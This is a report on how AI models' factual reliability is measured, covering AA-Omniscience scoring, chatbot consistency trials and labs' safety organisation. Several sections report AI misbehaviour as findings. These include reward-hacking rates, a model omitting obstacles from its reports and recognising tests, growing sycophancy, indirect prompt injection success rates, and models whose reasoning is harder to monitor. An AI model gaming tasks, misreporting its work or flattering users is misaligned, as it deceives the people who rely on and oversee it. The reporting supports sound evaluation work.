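Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from many developers, tests what models know and what they do when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or relied on knowing a particular text. One draft asked which case had addressed a point of contract law. Several cases could fit, so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020.

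The models have no search or other tools. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident and to decline rather than give a wrong answer, so a model that guesses is also failing to follow instructions. Another model grades the answers. When a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the grader marks 24.8 as correct, 25 as partly correct, 28.0 as wrong and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

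Artificial Analysis calculates three scores from these grades:

- accuracy = correct / all questions;
- index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions;
- hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted).

The index runs from −100, for a model that gets every question wrong, to +100, for one that gets every question right. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

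Here are two invented models, each with 100 questions and no partly correct answers.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | +5 | 45/50 = 90% |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | +30 | 10/60 = 17% |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B does much better on the index. None of the three scores measures how often the answers a model gives are wrong, which may be what a user cares about most. Model A got 45 of its 95 answers wrong (47%), and Model B got 10 of its 50 wrong (20%).

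A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that an index of zero would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested, since only three scored higher. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

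The first results also showed that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of its factual reliability. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model from Meta, did well on the index even though newer models beat it on most other tests.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and the 4.2% figure

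In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder, 3,000-question version that omits questions that had become too easy. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with an index of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

Accuracy minus the index gives the share of wrong answers, which is about 22% for Fable 5.1 (68 − 46). Carbon's index is 54 and its hallucination rate is 11%, so if it answered r% of the questions correctly, then r − 0.11 × (100 − r) = 54, which makes r about 59%.

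| | Correct | Wrong | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | About 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | About 22% | 46 | About 69% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but when it didn't know an answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Carbon declined or gave a partial answer to more than a third of the questions. The choice between them depends on how much harm a mistake does. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer instead of one, as with the 75% confidence target OpenAI has proposed for tests, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

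*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a much lower rate than the 11% on Artificial Analysis' own page. That page lists 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, so Voss probably attached Argon's figure to Carbon. Argon's index is no higher than 46, so it answered at most about half the questions correctly. Its very low hallucination rate therefore comes with less knowledge than Carbon has, or at least a greater tendency to decline questions it could answer.

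Voss also treats the rate as a share of all factual questions, but it is a share of the questions the model didn't get right. Argon gave wrong answers to 4% of those, which is only about 2% of all the questions. Carbon's wrong answers make up about 5% of all the questions, so a reader who makes both mistakes would, by coincidence, find the 4.2% figure nearly right for Carbon.

Other writers have misread the rate in the same way. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those figures can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The rate counts only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails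 Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* correctly explains that Grok 4.20's rate of 22%, then a record low, meant it gave a wrong answer about one in five times when it didn't have the right one.

Tom's Hardware concluded from Carbon's index of 54 that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information. Leaving out partly correct answers, about 93% of the answers Carbon gave were right, so the index doesn't mean that 54% of its answers are reliable. The figure for Fable 5.1 is about 76%. The questions were chosen to be hard, and the models couldn't look anything up.

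Progress over the past year also seems real. In November 2025 the best model's index was 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The new version is harder, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the improvement. Across 86 models, scores on the questions Artificial Analysis has published, which developers could have trained on, differed from scores on the private questions by an average of only 0.2 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies a single run per model, which is probably enough, since the index hardly changed when Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times.

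### When the model has something to read

People often use models with a document or a search engine, and AA-Omniscience doesn't test either. Google DeepMind's FACTS tests cover both uses, as well as questions to answer from memory and questions about images. In FACTS Grounding, the model receives a long document, and other models judge whether the document supports everything in its answer. The judges also reject answers that avoid the user's request, so a model can't do well by writing very little. An answer can pass this test and still be false if the document is wrong.

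A model can get better at declining unfamiliar questions without getting better at finding good evidence. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at release was 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. But in the magazine's own fact-checking test, the model verified only about a quarter of the statements, even fewer than its predecessor.

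In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and that the figure for Grok was nearly 52%.

These rates look much worse than Carbon's partly because they measure whole answers. If an answer makes ten separate claims and each has a 96% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Forum AI also graded the answers with its own model, although experts helped build it, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors, which is worrying if it holds up.

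### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Most benchmarks ask each question once or a few times. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks to see whether their answers changed. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff assessed the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

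The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the sensitive subjects. Their mistakes often involved facts that had changed or that differed between the UK's four nations. Some chatbots presented one nation's rule as if it applied across the UK.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the five chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives several examples:

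- On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the right answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.
- Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly support rate for asylum seekers, although £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025.
- On 4 August Gemini said that 12,210 people had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July.

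In the last example, the subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. Checking only the arithmetic would have missed this error. Gemini clearly had recent data, so the error came from how it used that data.

Full Fact chose questions for a British audience, with answers that could change or need careful qualification, so the results can't be used to estimate any chatbot's overall error rate. It is also hard to tell from the results why a chatbot's answers were inconsistent. The chatbot may have worded its answer differently, found different web pages, or run on a model that the developer had updated since the day before.

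Even a strong model has trouble answering the same question correctly every time. OpenAI reports that on AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model would need to be right on about 91% of individual attempts to get that score.

In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims that were spreading online and found 39 major errors in five months. When asked about an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight, most models wrongly said the picture was real. Some chatbots corrected their mistakes days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. This helps explain why the chatbots in the ten-week test resisted well-known false claims, since fact checkers had already published corrections of them.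 A new claim may not have been corrected yet.

Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, thinks the main problem is the tone of the answers, which is equally confident whether they are right, out of date or wrong. In research covered by Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the Open Data Institute warns that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or trust the system more than their own judgement.

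### Fifty known behaviours, tested again

Researchers have documented many odd behaviours in language models, and later models may no longer show them. A team including Owen Quinn of Stanford University collected 50 widely cited examples from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. It then gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, gives these results:

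- Nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared in newer models, on average about 16 months after a paper described them.
- The newest models almost never invented academic references.
- Some behaviours lasted much longer. Models went on describing Black women as resilient disproportionately often for more than three years.
- Three became stronger. Newer models approve of users' preferences more often, favour their own writing more strongly over that of people and other models, and are worse at producing random numbers.

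The team published the analysis in a blog post, without peer review, and its design may exaggerate the improvement. The original papers were public, so later models may have trained on text that discusses the same prompts. A behaviour can then disappear for those prompts but remain for others. The team also started with behaviours that researchers had noticed because they were striking, and some of these would probably look weaker in any second test.

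The stronger approval of users' preferences matters for reliability because a model that tends to agree with its user is less likely to point out the user's mistakes. Models' growing preference for their own writing could also make them even more lenient when reviewing their own code.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told *Nature*, however, that invented references have become more common in scientific papers since 2023. He thinks this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones. The problem can therefore grow even if each new model invents fewer references.

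### How often models cheat on a task

A model may know all the facts it needs and still only appear to have done its job. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for safety and security risks, measured how often models reward-hack. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives these rates across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
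|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. The order within that group is less informative than it looks, because a single scenario could account for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%. If every scenario counts equally, a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%. A single scenario could not explain the much higher rates of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

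GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate is compatible with OpenAI's finding that the model more often omits known obstacles from its reports, because a model can work honestly until it gets stuck and then not report what went wrong. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If it recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests and behaved better because of that, it may cheat more often in ordinary work.

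Google's newer models had the best results in another of Gray Swan's tests, on indirect prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Carbon, compared with 94.3% against the weakest model, from Nvidia. Resisting a stranger's instructions and doing a task without shortcuts are separate skills, and a company can successfully train one without the other.

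Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions. It has also developed 12 other safety tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's models were among the worst in both tests described here, so there is no sign that the partnership helped them.

### Comparing companies

One model could plausibly produce all these kinds of result on a single subject, such as the weekly payment to asylum seekers in the UK. Answering from memory, it may confidently give the old rate, which AA-Omniscience would count as wrong. If the prompt contains the current rules, the same model may answer correctly and pass a test like FACTS Grounding. With web access, it may find an old page one day and a new one the next. It may no longer invent a reference to support its answer. If asked to write a program that calculates the payments, it may write one that passes the tests without doing the calculation.

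A fair comparison between companies therefore needs the same questions and the same access to outside information. OpenAI's 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and Artificial Analysis' 4% for Argon come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable even though they are almost equal. Argon's 4% is a share of only the questions it didn't answer correctly, while OpenAI's figure may also count correctly answered questions in the total. Likewise, readers can't work out how much more reliable Carbon is from Forum AI's 52% for Grok's election answers and Carbon's 11%.

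The models also have to be comparable. Gray Swan's table pairs OpenAI's newest flagship with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out before Gemini 4. The table is good evidence about Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it doesn't show how often Gemini 4 Carbon cheats. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports Google's claim that Carbon takes fewer shortcuts and exploits fewer loopholes. Google first released Carbon only to selected cybersecurity companies, so most outsiders couldn't check that claim.

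Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Artificial Analysis lists an accuracy of 66% for Claude Opus 5.5 at one level of reasoning effort and an index of 48 at another. Because the two figures come from different settings, subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the model's share of wrong answers.

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, has a similar problem. According to IBTimes UK, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. OpenAI's model led by 5.5 percentage points. If Fable 5.2 had averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, its score on all 122 would be about 46% if it had completely failed the other nine and about 54% if it had fully completed them. Including those tasks could therefore remove a large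 part of the gap or widen it.

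## Who does this work inside the companies, and how does it reach products?

Large AI developers spread this work over several groups. Some researchers try to make models better at reasoning, others study whether models report honestly on what they did, evaluators test models before release, and product teams decide what customers get. At OpenAI, for example, alignment researchers developed confessions, the mathematics team trained the olympiad model, and product engineers helped build the code reviewer. Even the few teams whose names suggest a single programme, such as OpenAI's Reasoning Models team and Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group, covered only part of the work.

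### OpenAI

The model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad began with Alex Wei, a researcher on the MathGen team. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei says the ideas had started coming together about six months earlier and the final push took a couple of months. Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown joined him as the contest approached. Colleagues doubted the new technique but agreed Wei should be free to try it, and became more interested when it improved results on hard-to-verify tasks. About two months before the contest, one OpenAI researcher still put the chance of gold below one in three.

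The figure of three people excludes the groups that pretrain OpenAI's models, run its reinforcement learning and make long answers possible, and Wei says the work depended on them. Hsu adds that the team used the same infrastructure as everyone else.

Sharing it was easier because the team avoided methods that work only for mathematics. Brown and Wei had both worked on CICERO, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Brown had spent years on such projects, but AI was advancing so quickly that he no longer thought single-task systems were worth the time to build. For the same reason, the team had the model write its proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. Hsu told Scientific American that she and others at OpenAI were already applying the techniques outside mathematics.

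OpenAI's alignment researchers have posted about confessions and the code reviewer on their own blog, subtitled "Informal updates from the OpenAI team". The code-review post lists six authors and credits the rest of the Codex product team as collaborators.

Since July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams have been part of its research organisation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put them under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Chen told staff the change would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics argue that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product.

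The code reviewer supports Chen's case, because alignment researchers could train it with the product team and learn from how people used it. But a good reviewer also makes Codex more attractive to customers, so this example gives little indication of what would happen if a safety team wanted to hold back a profitable model.

Several earlier safety teams at OpenAI no longer exist. The company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team broke up in October 2024 when its leader resigned, and the company dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The status of the Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from models, is unclear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) includes OpenAI's response that the team remains.

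Jerry Tworek, who helped create o1 and ran OpenAI's Reasoning Models team, left in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. The American Bazaar reports that he wanted to work on models that keep learning without forgetting what they know, and that OpenAI repeatedly refused his requests for more resources. The disagreement reportedly ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought the company's existing language-model design was more promising.

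In April OpenAI split its OpenAI for Science team among its model, product and infrastructure groups. Prism, the team's research tool, went to the Codex team, Quartz (2026) reports. By November Chen was leading the core research group and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was leading a division called Applied, according to Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*. Chen argues for keeping research close to products because real use gives researchers faster feedback, according to Benzinga, citing the Financial Times. This arrangement probably favours reliability research that improves the current language models over research that would need a different kind of model.

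### Google DeepMind

Luong and Mirrokni, who led Google's research on mathematics and science with Deep Think, credit nearly 100 people for Aletheia and its underlying models. The paper on Aletheia has 28 authors. The acknowledgements list another 39 members of the Deep Think team and 31 people from Gemini Post-Training, the team that built the underlying model. Improvements can come from any of these groups, which is one reason it is hard to attribute Aletheia's scores to its checking loop alone.

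AlphaProof grew out of a different line of work at the company, which applied reinforcement learning to games such as Go. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* names David Silver as the lead researcher on the series of systems that includes AlphaProof. Sequoia has invested in Silver's new company, so it has a reason to credit him generously. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that he left Google DeepMind in January 2026. The two lines of work had some contact, since Luong and Mirrokni thank Thomas Hubert, the first author of the AlphaProof paper, for feedback.

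On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind and became its chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. One executive is therefore responsible for both the research and the main products that use it.

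The same reshuffle affected Aletheia's backers. In February, Luong and Mirrokni thanked six senior sponsors. Six months later, two of them, Jeff Dean and Quoc Le, were leaving to start a company called Discovery Loop, and Hassabis had changed jobs (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Le had also co-written the Aletheia paper.

Outside estimates suggest a wider loss of staff, although Google DeepMind is still growing. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers and engineers through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. One in four of those who left over the past year went to Anthropic.

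Nolan also reports a net loss of expertise in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, since 19.2% of leavers specialised in them but only 15.6% of new staff did. These percentages may not mean the company lost specialists overall, because more people joined than left. If two people joined for each one who left, the company would have gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost.

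### Anthropic, Amazon, DeepSeek and Meta

At Anthropic, interpretability researchers study what happens inside the models, and they traced how Claude adds numbers. An alignment team tests how the models behave, and it ran the experiments on whether a model's chain of thought mentions the hints it was given. Some researchers work on more than one of these projects. Jack Lindsey, for example, led both the addition study and the tests of introspection. Anthropic's system cards combine capability and alignment tests for a particular release, so they often contain more information about a product than the research papers do.

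Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group grew out of formal methods, the use of logic to prove that software behaves as intended. Amazon used logical solvers to check customers' access rules in its cloud service before it applied them to chatbots' answers. The group therefore already had much of the checking machinery, and the new part was translating ordinary language into logic.

DeepSeek reveals little about its internal structure, but its author lists show that some of the same people work on several kinds of verification. Zhihong Shao and Shirong Ma are both listed on the papers for R1, which learned from checkable answers; DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which used Lean; and DeepSeekMath-V2, which used a learned verifier. At Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and Aletheia came from largely separate projects. Author lists don't show who manages whom or how many unnamed people contributed.

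Meta's papers suggest that this work is split between research and internal engineering. The research on factual errors, such as Chain-of-Verification, used Llama models and standard research tests. The code-review systems RADAR and ARCTIC are tools for Meta's own programmers, and the papers about them use records of real changes to Meta's code.

### Two routes from research to product

OpenAI went from CriticGPT to a widely used code reviewer in about 16 months. It published CriticGPT in June 2024, but Trębacz and colleagues write that the methods of that period suited simpler tasks and weren't ready for practical use. OpenAI trained the new reviewer as part of two coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. People outside the company were using it widely by October 2025, and the account of how it worked followed in December.

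OpenAI couldn't release the checker it uses in training as is. During training, a checker can receive extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the programmer wanted. A reviewer of real code has to work with incomplete instructions and avoid claiming to know the programmer's intentions. Using one model for both jobs could also harm both, because a coding model trained to pass the reviewer's checks might learn to write overly cautious or stylised code.

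If a task requires a function to accept negative numbers, a checker that can read that requirement can confidently reject code that refuses them. A reviewer that sees only the finished code may be unable to tell whether the refusal is a mistake or deliberate, so it does better to say nothing or ask.

The product also improved the research, because OpenAI's internal use of the reviewer exposed inconsistencies in test datasets that the researchers had previously trusted.

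Google's Deep Think went from a contest to a product listing in about a year:

- In July 2025 an advanced version reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. An updated version later did similarly well at an international programming contest for university students.
- By January 2026 a newer version clearly outperformed the olympiad one on proof problems.
- In February 2026 Luong and Mirrokni wrote that Deep Think had moved into science, engineering and business use. Google had also used a version to help review theoretical computer science papers for STOC, a leading conference in the field.
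- By July 2026 Google DeepMind's website listed Deep Think as a variant of Gemini for research and computational engineering, alongside Flash and Pro.

A customer who uses Deep Think shouldn't assume that it includes Aletheia's checking loop, or that Aletheia's results apply to it.

Some of the research reaches users as advice. Google's second paper, on 18 research problems, recommends asking the model to look for a proof and a refutation at the same time, because asking only for a proof may lead it to support a false claim.

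OpenAI's olympiad techniques are harder to trace into products. Hsu said in 2025 that they weren't in GPT-5 and that OpenAI hoped to put them into later models, but she didn't name one. Testing may slow such transfers as models spend longer on each problem. Brown points out that if a model thinks about a problem for a month, testing it also takes a month.

### What each company discloses

The table compares how much developers have published about some of their main projects.

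| Project | Method | Weights | Data | Results | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model | Brief outline | Withheld | Withheld | Original proofs | No answer to problem 6 |
| OpenAI's code reviewer | Design choices, but no training recipe | Withheld | Withheld | Charts and usage figures | Weaker on Codex's code with little computation |
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | Structure of the loop, but not the training of the model | Withheld | Prompts and outputs published | Experts' grades | Most of its graded Erdős solutions were wrong |
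| Anthropic's introspection tests | Experimental steps | Withheld | Example prompts | Success rates | Best models succeeded in only about 20% of trials |
| Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks | Outline of the process | Withheld | Customers supply the policies | Best-case accuracy | No typical error rate advertised |
| DeepSeek's R1 and DeepSeekMath-V2 | Reward formulas and training steps | Released | Described, but mostly unreleased | Test scores and experts' grades | R1 paper lists unsuccessful attempts |
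| Meta's Chain-of-Verification | Full procedure | Released to researchers | Test sets described | Right and wrong answers counted | Some right answers lost |

Among developers whose models can compete with the leading ones, DeepSeek has published the most complete training recipes. A likely reason is that secrecy protects a developer less once it has released a model's weights. Anyone can already run the model, study its answers and use them to train another, so the developer gives up less by publishing the method. Publishing can also attract researchers who test and improve the work. Repeating R1's training exactly would still require the original questions and examples, most of which DeepSeek hasn't released.

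Companies that sell access to a closed model have more to lose from publishing their methods, because a rival could use them to build a competing product. Nolan recounts a Financial Times report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to the report, researchers found it harder to publish both valuable techniques and studies that might expose weaknesses in products. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

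Withholding unflattering studies is a bigger problem for readers than delaying them, because a method can look more reliable than it is if a company publishes its successful experiments and keeps back the failures. The rules don't stop every unflattering study. A paper published ten months after the Financial Times report reported that most of Aletheia's graded Erdős solutions were wrong.

Closed developers publish full methods for research models. Google DeepMind did so for SCoRe, and OpenAI released the step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. But they mostly don't disclose how they combine such methods in their best current models.

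Some of their reasons for secrecy are about safety. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, says that Pachocki called the report "confused" but worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Publishing a design that makes models both stronger and harder to monitor could encourage other companies to copy it.

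Secrecy also makes it harder to prevent such a race. In the summer of 2026, Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Outsiders would struggle to confirm that a company was keeping to this agreement if it kept its designs secret.

### Checks by people outside the company

The simplest outside check is to show finished work to an expert. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its model's olympiad proofs, and all three agreed on every one. The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs for readability, but posted the originals so that others could see exactly what the model had written.

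Google drew on a larger group for Aletheia. Luong and Mirrokni thank 27 experts for feedback and discussions, including Terence Tao and Thomas Bloom, who maintains the Erdős database. Google also published a 0-to-4 scale for the significance of results found with AI. Google rates its own best results at level 2, meaning publishable quality, and has submitted those papers to journals. Journal referees will check them more independently, since Google doesn't choose the referees.

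Shared challenges such as First Proof and the 2025 olympiad let outsiders compare companies on the same questions, but in First Proof the companies decided how much help their models received. In a stricter challenge, the organisers would fix how much human help and computation each model gets, and would choose the graders.

None of these checks covers what happens during training or inside a company, so developers have begun to let in outside evaluators. Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. Employees may share most information with them, but not model architectures, which Anthropic considers too likely to leak. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, also a non-profit, assessed its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings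 METR could share.

These evaluators can see much more than a mathematician who receives a finished proof, but the company still controls their access and, at least in OpenAI's pilot, some of what they publish. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher on the OpenAI side, worried that METR would get too little access.

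In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They also deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Public evidence can't settle who is right. The case still matters for outside checking, because evaluators depend on employees to explain systems and point out problems. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help both employees and companies.

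David Robinson, head of OpenAI's safety department according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, left soon afterwards. He blamed the company's culture and what he considered an unsafe approach to development.

Researchers at competing companies also work together. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor chains of thought. Its co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They agreed on the aim, but the paper didn't bind their companies.

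### Staff, computing power and training recipes

None of the companies publishes how many people work on reasoning, calibration and verification. Zeki analyzed 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies and estimates that OpenAI's technical staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022, Anthropic's by 152% and Google DeepMind's by 27%. These figures don't separate reliability research from other work. They also leave out managers and may miss people with no public profile.

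Less is known about computing power. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to Superalignment in 2023 but dissolved the team the next year, and the pledge doesn't show how much the team used. No comparable figure is public for OpenAI's current work on verification. Reports that the company turned down Tworek's requests show that researchers compete for computing power, but the reports give no amounts.

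Developers of the leading closed models also keep their training recipes private, so outsiders can't tell how much of an improvement came from a better verifier rather than a larger model, more training or more attempts per question.
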